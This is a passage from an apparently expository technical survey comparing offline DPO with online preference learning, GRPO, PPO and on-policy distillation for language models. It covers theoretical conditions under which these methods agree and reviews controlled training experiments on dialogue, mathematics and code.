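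Lanchantin and colleagues subtract the mean but leave out the division, which preserves the size of the gaps. They also leave out the averaging over each reply's tokens. That averaging gives each token of a long bad reply a smaller push than each token of a short one, and earlier work had found that this biases training.

If every reply in a group earns the same reward, all the rewards equal the mean and all the advantages are zero, so only the KL term can move the student. This happens whether the replies are all excellent or all useless, because the baseline is the group's own mean. Suppose a program marks answers right or wrong. If the student solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, 66 per cent of groups of eight contain no right answer. If it solves the problem 95 per cent of the time, 66 per cent contain no wrong answer. At a success rate of 50 per cent, fewer than 1 per cent of groups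 have identical rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, a student trained with GRPO therefore learns mainly from problems that are neither very easy nor very hard for it.

DPO on the student's own samples also learns nothing from a prompt when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, because they yield no preference pair. In the mathematics runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, training skipped roughly half the prompts in each batch for this reason. A graded score would help in some of these cases, because two wrong answers could then receive different scores, but it can't help when the student writes the same reply every time.

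### Online and semi-online DPO

Online DPO applies the usual DPO loss to pairs of replies that the student has just written. In the algorithm from Guo and colleagues, a language model judge scores each pair in both orders and the algorithm averages the scores, which reduces any preference for whichever reply comes first. The same procedure works with other losses on pairs, such as IPO.

The student's parameters now determine both which replies appear and what loss those replies get. Guo and colleagues differentiate only the loss and ignore the parameters' effect on which replies appear. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes this as drawing the pairs from π_θ−, a copy of the student through which no gradient flows. An online DPO step therefore has no term that estimates how the average reward would change, so it is not a policy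 gradient step.

In the four-reply example, DPO on pairs sampled from the student still comes surprisingly close to the policy gradient. At the reference policy, averaging the DPO gradient over all the pairs the student might sample gives −0.020 for A, +0.012 for B, +0.013 for C and −0.005 for D. As with the policy gradient, A goes down most and both B and C go up. Because the pairs come from the student, how strongly training acts on a reply again depends on how often the student writes it. But C's push is only slightly larger than B's, compared with 1.7 times as large under the policy gradient, because a choice between two replies doesn't record how much better C is.

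Sampling online doesn't fix one-sided labels either. When the judge always prefers C, the pairs that raise C's margin become rarer as C becomes more likely, which slows the drift but doesn't reverse it. With a noisy judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model, the updates from each pair cancel on average once the student reaches the true optimum, so training can settle there.

With online DPO, a developer can change the student's target behaviour by rewriting the judge's instructions instead of collecting a new dataset. When Guo and colleagues instructed the judge to prefer shorter replies, the student's average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and its replies still beat those of the supervised starting model.

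In fully online training, the machines that generate text must wait for new parameters after every update. Semi-online DPO refreshes the generating copy of the student only every s steps, so that copy can write many replies in parallel between refreshes. Lanchantin and colleagues used values of s between 5 and 100. Iterative DPO, an older variant, goes through a whole dataset before the student writes new replies. DPO works despite these delays because its loss does not require the replies to come from any particular model.

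Using stale replies is harder to justify in GRPO than in PPO. The argument for PPO's per-token ratio depends on each token having its own advantage, but GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole reply. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore ran GRPO only on fresh samples, where the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

In semi-online training, the reference policy can stay frozen at the starting model or change whenever the generating copy does. If it changes, β limits only how far the student moves from the latest reference, so over the whole run the student can drift much further from the starting model than it would with the same β and a frozen reference.

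### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a teacher's probabilities replace the judge's score, and training minimises the KL divergence from student to teacher:

KL(π ‖ π_T) = average over the student's replies of [log π(y | x) − log π_T(y | x)]

Researchers call this direction the reverse KL. Differentiating it gives two terms, because the student's parameters affect both which replies it writes and the value of log π inside the brackets. The second of these terms is the average of ∇ log π, which is zero. To reduce the divergence, training moves the parameters along

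average over the student's replies of [log π_T(y | x) − log π(y | x)] × ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient of −KL(π ‖ π_T) is the policy gradient with log(π_T / π) as the reward. Training raises the probability of replies to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, and lowers the probability of replies to which the teacher assigns a lower one. The standard objective also reduces to −KL(π ‖ π_T) if the reward is log(π_T / π_ref) and β is 1, because the reference policy cancels out.

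The log-probability of a reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the grade splits into one number per token. Thinking Machines uses that number directly as the token's advantage. Strictly, the advantage should also include the grades of the tokens that follow, since the token helps to determine them, but Thinking Machines leaves them out because it found no practical benefit from including them.

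In one of its examples, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and missed that they would melt. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning by giving them low probability. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which was predictable from that reasoning. A reward for correctness would have given the whole reply a single low score, without showing where the error was.

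This objective includes nothing about the task. If the teacher is the true optimum for the four-reply target at β = 0.1, its grades at the start are −2.39 for A, −0.39 for B, +1.61 for C and −3.39 for D. These are the four targets divided by β, minus a constant, and distilling from this teacher is the same problem as reinforcement learning on the target. But if a brisk teacher writes B 80 per cent of the time, C 10 per cent, and A and D 5 per cent each, a student that copies it perfectly will write C, the best reply, less often than before training.

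The same thing can happen with real models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) distilled a student that scored 56.7 on a mathematics competition towards a smaller teacher that scored 51.3, and the student's score fell to about 50. Their alternative also uses a copy of the teacher from before its reinforcement learning. The reward is log(π_T / π_T,before), which measures only what that training changed. This is the implicit reward from the derivation of DPO, taken from a trained model instead of fitted to preference choices. It recovers the teacher's original reward, up to scale and a constant per prompt, if the teacher reached the optimum of its objective.

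A logarithm can also produce extreme grades. If the student gives a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the grade is about −13, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) always keep the reverse-KL grade if the teacher gives the token at least as high a probability as the student does, and otherwise keep it with probability π_T / π. Where they drop the grade, they train the student towards the teacher's most likely alternatives, so the student still learns from the teacher on those tokens.

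### What online learning needs and what it can't reach

Offline DPO needs a judge only to build its dataset, but an online method needs one throughout training, fast enough to score the student's replies as they are generated. Human labels would cost too much at that volume, so the judge is usually a program, a reward model or a language model.

A reward model trained on stored preferences brings back part of the offline problem because, as Guo and colleagues point out, the text it scores moves steadily away from the text it was trained on. They use a general language model as the judge partly to avoid this. That judge also makes errors, and a student that repeatedly samples replies and learns from those that score well is likely to produce some that the judge scores too highly.

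On-policy distillation has a stricter requirement, because it needs the teacher's probability for every token the student wrote. A teacher that only returns text can't provide these probabilities, although it could still write examples or choose between replies. But grading takes little compute, because the teacher needs only one pass over the finished text, and Thinking Machines notes that the teacher can also grade partial replies.

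Online methods also need compute to write replies during training. Lanchantin and colleagues dedicated 8 GPUs to generation and 32 to training. Feng and colleagues stress that the compute needed for generation grows with the size of the student, because a larger model takes longer to write each reply and has to write its own. Stored pairs, by contrast, can be reused to train any number of students.

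A student can learn only from replies it writes, and more computation doesn't remove this main limitation. In the example, C has a probability of 0.15, and 52 per cent of groups of four don't contain it. If the student wrote C once in 10,000 replies, it would need about 6,900 samples for an even chance of seeing it once. Until then, training would settle on B, and no measurement of reward would reveal a problem. In DPO, a stored pair with C preferred to D gives a gradient on C's logit that starts at 0.05 however rarely the student writes C, so a teacher that can supply good replies can show the student ones it might never find itself.

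The reverse KL has the same limitation. Xing and colleagues observe that if the student never explores some of the things the teacher writes, it receives little direct penalty for leaving them out. Thinking Machines therefore first trains the student on teacher-written text, so that it can produce the teacher's kind of reply, and then lets it practise. Xing and colleagues combine the two steps within one reply. The teacher writes the opening, and the student learns to imitate it and continues from there.

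## What the proofs say about when the two methods agree

DPO and reinforcement learning on the standard objective have the same best policy when these conditions hold:

- The choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for the same reward that reinforcement learning maximises, and there are enough labels to measure the win rates accurately.
- The pairs cover every reply the student might write, so that a chain of comparisons links any two of them.
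- Some setting of the student's parameters produces the best policy π*. Theorists then call π* realisable.
- Training reaches the minimum of its loss.

Most of the proofs compare DPO with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to the stored choices and then trains the student on that model's scores. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that the two methods agree under one further condition, that the reward model can express the true reward. In distillation, a judge can score the student's replies directly, without a learned reward model.

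### When the pairs leave replies out

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a counterexample with three possible replies. The reference policy produces y₁ and y₂ with equal probability and never produces y₃. The dataset contains one pair, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂. Any student that never produces y₂ minimises the DPO loss, including one that assigns 10 per cent probability to y₁ and 90 per cent to y₃. RLHF can't produce that student, because any probability on y₃ makes the KL penalty infinite. The paper also proves that every policy RLHF can reach minimises the DPO loss, so the DPO solutions include all the RLHF solutions and some others that may be much worse. The effect also appeared in a toy experiment with eight prompts, eight replies and small networks, where DPO raised the probability of one uncovered reply from 0.11 to 0.23.

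The counterexample depends partly on a label that always favours the same reply, which Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) consider unrealistic. In *The Importance of Online Data*, they show that DPO can fail even when its implicit reward is almost exactly right on the covered replies. Suppose the implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both y₁ and y₂. The gap between them is still correct, so the error doesn't affect the DPO loss. But with β = 0.1, each reply has only e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90 times its proper probability, and the missing tenth goes to y₃, which again makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite.

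Song and colleagues turn this into two coverage conditions. Global coverage requires a constant C such that π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C for every reply and every possible policy π. They prove that DPO has no performance guarantee unless this condition holds, in which case it falls short of the best policy by at most a multiple of C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference policy's replies. RLHF needs only local coverage, which limits the same ratio just for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. The proof assumes that the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′. The KL penalty then keeps the trained student within a divergence of 2R′/β, so the condition doesn't have to cover policies further away.

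Both guarantees are very loose for real language models. A network gives every token some probability, so global coverage always holds for some C, but C must be at least 1/π_ref(y | x) for the least likely reply. For a 100-token reply in which each token has probability one half, that is already about 10³⁰. The RLHF bound can also be weak. If R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the permitted divergence is 20, and Song and colleagues note that the probability ratios can grow exponentially with the divergence. The negative result shows that a bad policy can satisfy the assumptions about DPO, but *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that it's unclear whether DPO training would ever return that policy.

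An experiment with a small change to DPO supports the explanation better than the bounds do. Song and colleagues kept the DPO loss on stored pairs and added a KL penalty measured on fresh replies from the student, which nobody labelled or scored. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49, and the win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2 to 46.4 per cent. So some of the benefit of online training comes from using the student's own replies, even without new judgements of them. PPO still did better in comparable runs, so this is probably not the whole benefit.

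Shared parameters can make up for missing coverage. Song and colleagues consider a student that represents three replies by features spaced evenly along a line. Suppose the only stored pair compares the reply at one end with the middle reply, and the middle reply is preferred. Training then makes the reply at the other end more likely, though it appears in no pair, and makes the middle reply less likely. This is the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues observed. Here it helps if the reply at the other end is the best of the three, but does harm if that reply is bad.

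Coverage can also improve during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO in rounds. In each round, the student writes a batch of pairs, a judge labels them with the true Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the student is updated to minimise the DPO loss on that batch. If the batch is large enough, the update brings the student closer to π*. Its next replies are more like those of π*, so the next batch is more informative.

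Kim and colleagues prove that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The number of labels needed to reach an error of ε grows like C log(1/ε), where C now measures how poorly policies near the start cover π*. Any method that relies on pairs from the starting policy needs at least about C/ε² labels in the worst case. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore doubles the number of labels online but multiplies it by 100 offline.

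The theorem needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the student is a log-linear model with fixed features that can express π*. The features must also vary enough under π*, and coverage must change smoothly with distance from π*. Each round uses only its own batch of n noisy labels, which isn't enough to locate π* much more precisely than about 1/√n, so the error can shrink exponentially only until it reaches about that level.

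The lower bound for offline learning depends on where the pairs come from. If another model writes them, the bound depends on how well that model covers π*, so offline training could need far fewer pairs if a strong teacher writes the replies. Kim and colleagues also construct a sampler that needs only two rounds and uses a design computed before training. They prove faster rates when the teacher can score replies and the student learns from reward differences, because these don't have the randomness of individual choices.

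### When the student can't express the best policy

A student with limited capacity may be unable to match all the win rates at once. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then returns the compromise that minimises the mismatch between the true win probabilities and those implied by the student, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. These weights determine which errors remain, and the student can end up worse than it started. The weights would make no difference if the student could match every win rate.

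In their example, the replies y₁, y₂ and y₃ have rewards 2, 3 and 1. The student has a single adjustable number θ, and writes the three replies with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising the probability of y₁ relative to y₃ also lowers that of y₂, which is the best reply. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO can go wrong here when β is large, but the problem is already visible at β = 1:

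| Training | θ | y₁ (reward 2) | y₂ (reward 3) | y₃ (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all pairs compare y₁ with y₃ | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, almost all pairs compare y₁ with y₂ | −0.5 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
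| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | −1.0 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

The labels here are unlimited and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the reference policy covers all three replies equally. Yet DPO can end anywhere between θ = −2 and θ = 1, depending only on the mix of pairs. When comparisons of y₁ with y₃ dominate, DPO fits the reward gap between those two replies almost perfectly but makes the best reply rare. Reinforcement learning trains the same limited student but weights replies by how often the student writes them, so it finds the best trade-off available. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO under global coverage does not cover this case, because it also assumes that the student's implicit reward is accurate.

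Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of every stored reply to absorb the part of the reward that the student can't express. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 per cent after DPO and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO. This large gain doesn't establish that DPO did worse because of the student's limited capacity, because offsets for individual replies might also help by absorbing noisy labels.

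RLHF has a weakness of its own, since its reward model can also be too limited. Shi and colleagues compare the methods with unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | The reward model can express the true reward | The reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| The student can express π* | Both reach π* | DPO is at least as good |
| The student can't express π* | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

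When the student is the limitation, RLHF has the advantage almost by definition, because perfect reinforcement learning on the true reward finds the best policy the student can express. More surprisingly, online DPO may not close this gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates resemble reinforcement learning. The choice of loss can therefore matter even when the student writes its own replies. When the reward model and the student are limited in exactly the same way, offline DPO and RLHF perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

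Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, using another GPT-2 model as the true reward. They limited the student by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Online DPO did worse than reinforcement learning when only the student was limited, and better when only the reward model was. It also did better when both were limited, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a very weak reward model. The models were small, but the experiment directly varied the conditions the theory describes.

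When a student distils a judge, the left-hand column usually applies. If the judge's score is the target, it is correct by definition, and the proofs predict that reinforcement learning will do at least as well as DPO. If the score only approximates what the developer wants, optimising it exactly is less valuable, and DPO on direct choices by a better judge could do better.

### Why a reward model might help without adding information

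In RLHF, the reward model learns from the same stored choices as DPO. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, processing those choices can't add information about the preferences that produced them. The replies the student then writes don't add any either. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why RLHF still so often works better.

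If the student and the reward model can express exactly the same set of rewards, and optimisation is perfect, then DPO and RLHF provably have the same solutions regardless of which replies the pairs cover. (With a reference policy, the proof also needs the best solutions to be realisable.) This is consistent with the advantage for RLHF in Song and colleagues' work, because that advantage depends on bounding the reward model's scores and on a KL penalty that makes the bound matter. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an unbounded reward model could give an enormous score to a reply the pairs don't cover, and RLHF could then fail just as DPO does.

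In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, however, the gap remained even when the loss, the starting model and the human choices were the same. On a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, offline DPO won 49.7 per cent of comparisons with human-written summaries, and a second pass through the data raised this to 52.2 per cent. They also trained a reward model on the same choices and used it to label new summaries from the offline DPO model. Another round of DPO on those labels reached 59.3 per cent.

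Their explanation is that judging a reply can be easier to learn than writing one. A network tends to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so it may learn a good reward from a dataset too small for learning a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then uses computation to find a policy that does well on that reward. In effect, RLHF searches only among policies optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all the policies the network can express.

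Shi and colleagues explain more precisely why the policy is harder to learn. A reward model scores a finished reply, but a student has to choose each token according to how good the possible continuations are, which depends on both the reward and what the reference policy would write next. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. They prove this for a task with two-token replies, where the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n labels, the squared error of a reward model designed to find such a pattern shrinks like k log(d)/n, while the error of any DPO estimator shrinks no faster than d/n. If 100 of 10,000 features are relevant, the reward model's error is about 11 times smaller, ignoring constants.

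Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the student were almost as good at picking the best of several summaries, and that larger ones brought no clear improvement. They also tested two tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. In the first, summaries were only two words long, so the policy should be about as simple as the reward. Online DPO won 23.2 per cent of comparisons and offline DPO won 21.9 per cent. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a hidden reference summary reappears in order. A judge would need to know the reference to score accurately, and a writer who knew it could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO scored 0.352.

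Both results fit the explanation, but neither is a strong test of it. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so the stored pairs cover them better, and coverage theory also predicts the same small gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries for new prompts, so its labels were probably poor, and poor labels would remove the benefit of online training under almost any theory.

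It would be evidence against the explanation if, on some task, reward models predicted unseen choices no better than DPO's implicit reward, yet training online on their labels still helped a lot. It would also be evidence against it if reward models predicted much better but online training added nothing, even though the student could find good replies. A more direct test would restrict offline training to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. If online training still did better, the explanation would be wrong. However, Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to impose this restriction other than RLHF.

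The puzzle does not arise when a judge stays available throughout training. Each score it gives a fresh reply adds information about the target that the stored data don't contain. Online distillation from a judge can therefore beat DPO on a fixed dataset even if learning to judge replies is no easier than learning to write them.

### Must the best policy prefer the chosen reply?

Yang and colleagues propose a different condition for agreement. Their theorem states that DPO and reinforcement learning optimise equivalent objectives if and only if π* gives the chosen reply a higher probability than the rejected one in every stored pair. For any policy, let δ be the log-probability of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one. The formula for the best policy gives

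δ* = δ_ref + (reward gap) / β

where δ* and δ_ref are the values for π* and the reference policy. The condition is δ* > 0. It fails when the reference policy favours the rejected reply so strongly that the KL penalty outweighs the reward gap.

DPO's derivation doesn't need this condition, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The derivation replaces the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model with β(δ* − δ_ref), and the equation above makes these two quantities equal whether δ* is positive or negative.

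The DPO gradient leads to the same conclusion. If the chosen reply wins a fraction p of comparisons, the average push on the margin m is proportional to

p − σ(βm)

When labels follow Bradley–Terry frequencies, this is zero at the margin of π*, whatever the sign of δ*. So if coverage is sufficient and the student can express π*, the two methods agree even where the theorem implies they can't.

The two methods can also disagree when Yang and colleagues' condition holds. In the example of the person who has lost a job, π* clearly prefers C to D, but a judge that picks C every time makes p equal to 1, so the push never reaches zero. The one-sided labels cause the disagreement, and a reward model trained on them would have the same problem unless something limited its scores.

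Yang and colleagues also describe an "undesirable solution space" of policies that favour the chosen reply more than the reference policy did but still give the rejected one a higher probability. When δ* is negative, π* is in this set. They accept that reinforcement learning can reach such a policy too, and call it the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. So they are objecting to the standard objective, which their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization, changes by adding a constraint that favours the chosen reply.

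A developer might reasonably want that constraint if the stored replies are short and the rejected one is dangerous, but it makes less sense as a general rule for text. A good model might write careful answers 95 per cent of the time and word each one differently, so that any particular careful answer has a tiny probability. If the same model writes "I don't know" 1 per cent of the time, that phrase will be far likelier than the careful answer in a stored pair, even though the model behaves well.

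Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradient becomes too weak to reverse a strong initial preference for the rejected reply. The gradient does weaken as the margin m grows, but β determines how quickly. Suppose the chosen reply starts out 1,000 times less likely than the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the gradient's scaling factor σ(−βm) starts at 0.5 and is still 0.33 when the two replies become equally likely. With β = 1, it has fallen to 0.001 by then, but a large β is meant to keep the student close to the reference policy.

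### From proofs to large networks

Nobody can check most of these conditions for a large model. Developers can't compute π*, so they can't measure how closely the student can match it. Gopalan and colleagues' example establishes only that the reversal is possible. A model with billions of parameters may be flexible enough that the reversal rarely happens, or it may share parameters between replies in ways that cause similar conflicts.

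The simplifications also leave out much of what happens in training. Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis assumes that β is large enough to keep the student near the reference policy, but the DPO models in Song and colleagues' experiments reached divergences of 45 and 69 from it. Kim and colleagues assume fixed features, but a network changes its internal representation of replies as it learns. Shi and colleagues' sample-size theorem covers replies of two tokens and does not directly extend to longer ones.

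Many of the negative results concern policies that minimise a loss, but a real run usually stops before reaching a minimum. Xu and colleagues' counterexample also leaves out the training details that determine which minimising policy a network would reach. The proofs therefore don't show how large the difference between DPO and online reinforcement learning will be in a particular run.

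## Controlled training runs that compare offline and online learning

To measure the difference between offline and online learning in practice, researchers train student models that are otherwise as similar as possible. They have never matched everything, so each result depends partly on what else differed. Later comparisons follow the designs of two studies from 2024. One changed only the source of the replies, and the other compared DPO and PPO as complete methods. Both used models that are now old, but later work still builds on their findings and disputes them.

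### Changing only the source of the replies

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained both offline and online students with IPO, the squared loss on pairs. In place of human raters, a preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the stored pairs in four public datasets. These covered summarisation, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The offline students trained directly on these labels. For the online students, the researchers trained a smaller preference model on the same labels and used it to judge the pairs each student wrote. The large model then evaluated every finished student.

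The two groups therefore shared prompts, loss, starting model and original labels. Their compute budgets differed because the online runs also had to train a preference model and generate text. Tang and colleagues compared students at equal KL divergence from the starting model rather than at equal compute. The tuning favoured the offline group, which was run with several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online group used one fixed configuration.

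Online students still generally did better at the same divergence from the starting model, and on all four datasets the best online student beat the best offline one. The difference was clearest for summarisation and helpful dialogue. In both groups, quality rose and then fell as students moved away from the starting model. It presumably fell because they were fitting errors in what they had learned from.

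Seeing a wider range of replies does not fully explain why online students do better. To test this explanation, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, with its label, and trained a new student on them offline. In the original order, this reproduces the online run, since each update uses the same data. In random order, the new student did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to the online student. The replies, labels and loss were the same, so the order alone made the difference. With shuffled data, the student often trained on replies very different from those it was writing at the time. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the replies apparently don't have to come from the very latest version of the student.

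Another possible explanation was that the stored replies were too poor. To test this, the researchers had the final online student write both replies in every pair and the large model label them. A student trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model and performed far worse than the model that had written its data. This result is discouraging for distilling a strong model through pairs of its replies. A likely reason is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two replies, so whatever makes both of them better than the student's own replies cancels out.

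Results on other datasets supported this reading. Pairing a reply from the starting model with one from an early online checkpoint worked better than pairing replies from an early and a late checkpoint, although the replies in both kinds of pair differed clearly in quality. Including at least one reply from the starting model seemed essential. The original dataset was also hard to beat. The starting model had learned from the replies in that dataset, so they too were close to what the student would write.

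The third test treated each student as a classifier that picks whichever reply in a pair has the higher implicit reward. Offline students agreed with the large model on 60 to 70 per cent of the stored pairs. Online students agreed on just under 50 per cent, no better than guessing, yet they wrote better replies. Among the offline students, classification accuracy had little correlation with writing quality. Training also made the stored winning replies less likely for all students, most of all the offline ones, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. A falling DPO or IPO loss on stored pairs is therefore poor evidence that a student is learning to write better.

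The researchers also tried a loss that only imitates the winner of each pair, to test whether contrasting two replies was itself the problem. Online training still did better on summarisation and helpful dialogue, but not on Chat Arena. With this loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so the order of the data seems to matter mainly for losses that lower one reply's probability while raising another's.

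Larger students did not close the gap either. It narrowed slowly between 770 million and 11 billion parameters on two of the three tasks, and the result on the third, Chat Arena, was unclear. The students trained on shuffled online data caught up faster than those trained on the original pairs, so coverage may explain more of the gap in larger models.

The design probably understates what online training can do when the true judge is available throughout. The online students here learned from a small copy of the judge, which became less accurate as their outputs grew less like the data it was trained on.

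### DPO against PPO in dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues compared complete methods, so the source of the replies, the training signal and the loss all changed together. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the student writes new replies between rounds of training. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with Llama 2 7B as the student, they scored the results with a reward model not used in training. DPO averaged 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies to DPO's in 42 per cent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36 per cent to 28. Fresh replies thus closed more than half of the reward gap between DPO and PPO, even with the DPO loss.

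Safety training gave a more mixed result, with iterative DPO matching PPO on safety but not on helpfulness. In each preference pair, the more helpful reply won if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one won. When DPO started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, the trained model gave safe replies 55.4 per cent of the time. First fine-tuning the model on safe replies from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8 per cent. Four rounds of iterative DPO, which uses fresh replies, raised it to 99.9 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent for PPO. On a helpfulness scale where zero is the score of an existing safety-trained model, iterative DPO scored −2.96 and PPO scored +1.69.

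PPO's advantage was largest in competitive programming, where test cases show whether a program works. These are the results for a student with 34 billion parameters:

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| Offline DPO | not run | not run | not run | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
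| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

The APPS figures are the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved. For CodeContests, the student wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that had passed the public tests. After one pass through the data, the offline DPO student wrote many meaningless fragments of code. PPO's advantage depended on the size of the student. A 7-billion-parameter student trained with PPO solved 29.4 per cent of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the 30.0 per cent solved after supervised fine-tuning.

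The test cases gave both methods nearly perfect feedback, so a bad scorer can't explain these results. But the two methods trained on different replies. PPO used only the student's own programs, while the offline DPO pairs for CodeContests came from programs in the dataset, and iterative DPO on APPS used a dataset solution as the chosen reply whenever none of the student's five attempts worked.

Tuning mattered as much as the choice of method. A basic version of PPO with a batch size of 64 solved 18.0 per cent of the introductory problems, far fewer than the model it started from. Rescaling the advantages raised this to 38.1 per cent, a larger batch raised it to 42.3 per cent, and a reference policy that slowly follows the student raised it to 44.4 per cent. A comparison with the basic version would have made iterative DPO look much better than PPO.

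### Separating fresh replies from the loss

In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison of offline, semi-online and online training. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the runs on each task used the same prompts and scorer. For open-ended requests, the scorer was the reward model Athene-RM-8B.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
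| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Math500 measures accuracy on competition-style problems. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how a judge rates a model's replies to open-ended requests compared with a baseline model's replies. An earlier version of GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval replies, and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard replies. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

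With the same loss, online DPO scores 5.0 points higher than offline DPO on Math500, 29.9 higher on AlpacaEval and 12.2 higher on Arena-Hard. GRPO also trains on fresh replies, but it uses a different loss and learns from scores instead of choices. Compared with online DPO, it scores 0.6 points lower on Math500 and 7.9 lower on AlpacaEval, but 3.9 higher on Arena-Hard. The Math500 difference is smaller than its standard error. The other two look too large to be sampling noise, but one favours online DPO and the other favours GRPO. If a policy gradient on raw scores were the main reason online training works, GRPO should have beaten online DPO consistently, and offline DPO should not have been so far behind online DPO.

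Other variations of the loss made little difference in mathematics. Performance barely changed when the researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one, so that DPO used all the replies as GRPO does, or when they added the GRPO loss to that version. An extra term to keep the probability of the chosen replies high did not help, and that probability had not fallen much without the term. So likelihood displacement may be less of a problem when the student has just written both replies.

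How stale the replies can be depends on the task. In mathematics, refreshing the copy of the model that generates replies every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing it at every step. For open-ended requests, where 32 steps covered all 1,000 training prompts, training with an interval of 100 steps was too unstable with the chosen settings. An interval of 10 steps almost matched online DPO on AlpacaEval but scored more than 7 points lower on Arena-Hard.

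The comparison did not equalise compute, because GRPO processes more replies per update. DPO often diverged suddenly until the researchers changed an optimiser setting, and the version of GRPO that averages over reply length was less stable than the one they used. In open-ended training, replies grew longer because the reward model scored longer replies higher. The researchers partly compensated by using a length-adjusted reward to choose checkpoints, but some of the large gain on AlpacaEval may still reflect the reward model and the judge giving high scores to the same kinds of replies.

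In the same experiments, training on one skill alone could weaken another. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on mathematics and open-ended prompts together gave 57.3 on Math500, close to the student trained only on mathematics, and 57.1 on Arena-Hard, better than the student trained only on open-ended requests.

These findings conflict with the poor results for iterative DPO on coding tasks. Xu and colleagues refreshed the replies only between rounds and sometimes used a dataset's solution as the chosen reply, while Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed them much more often and used only the student's own replies. Either difference could explain the conflict, as could the difference between code and mathematics.

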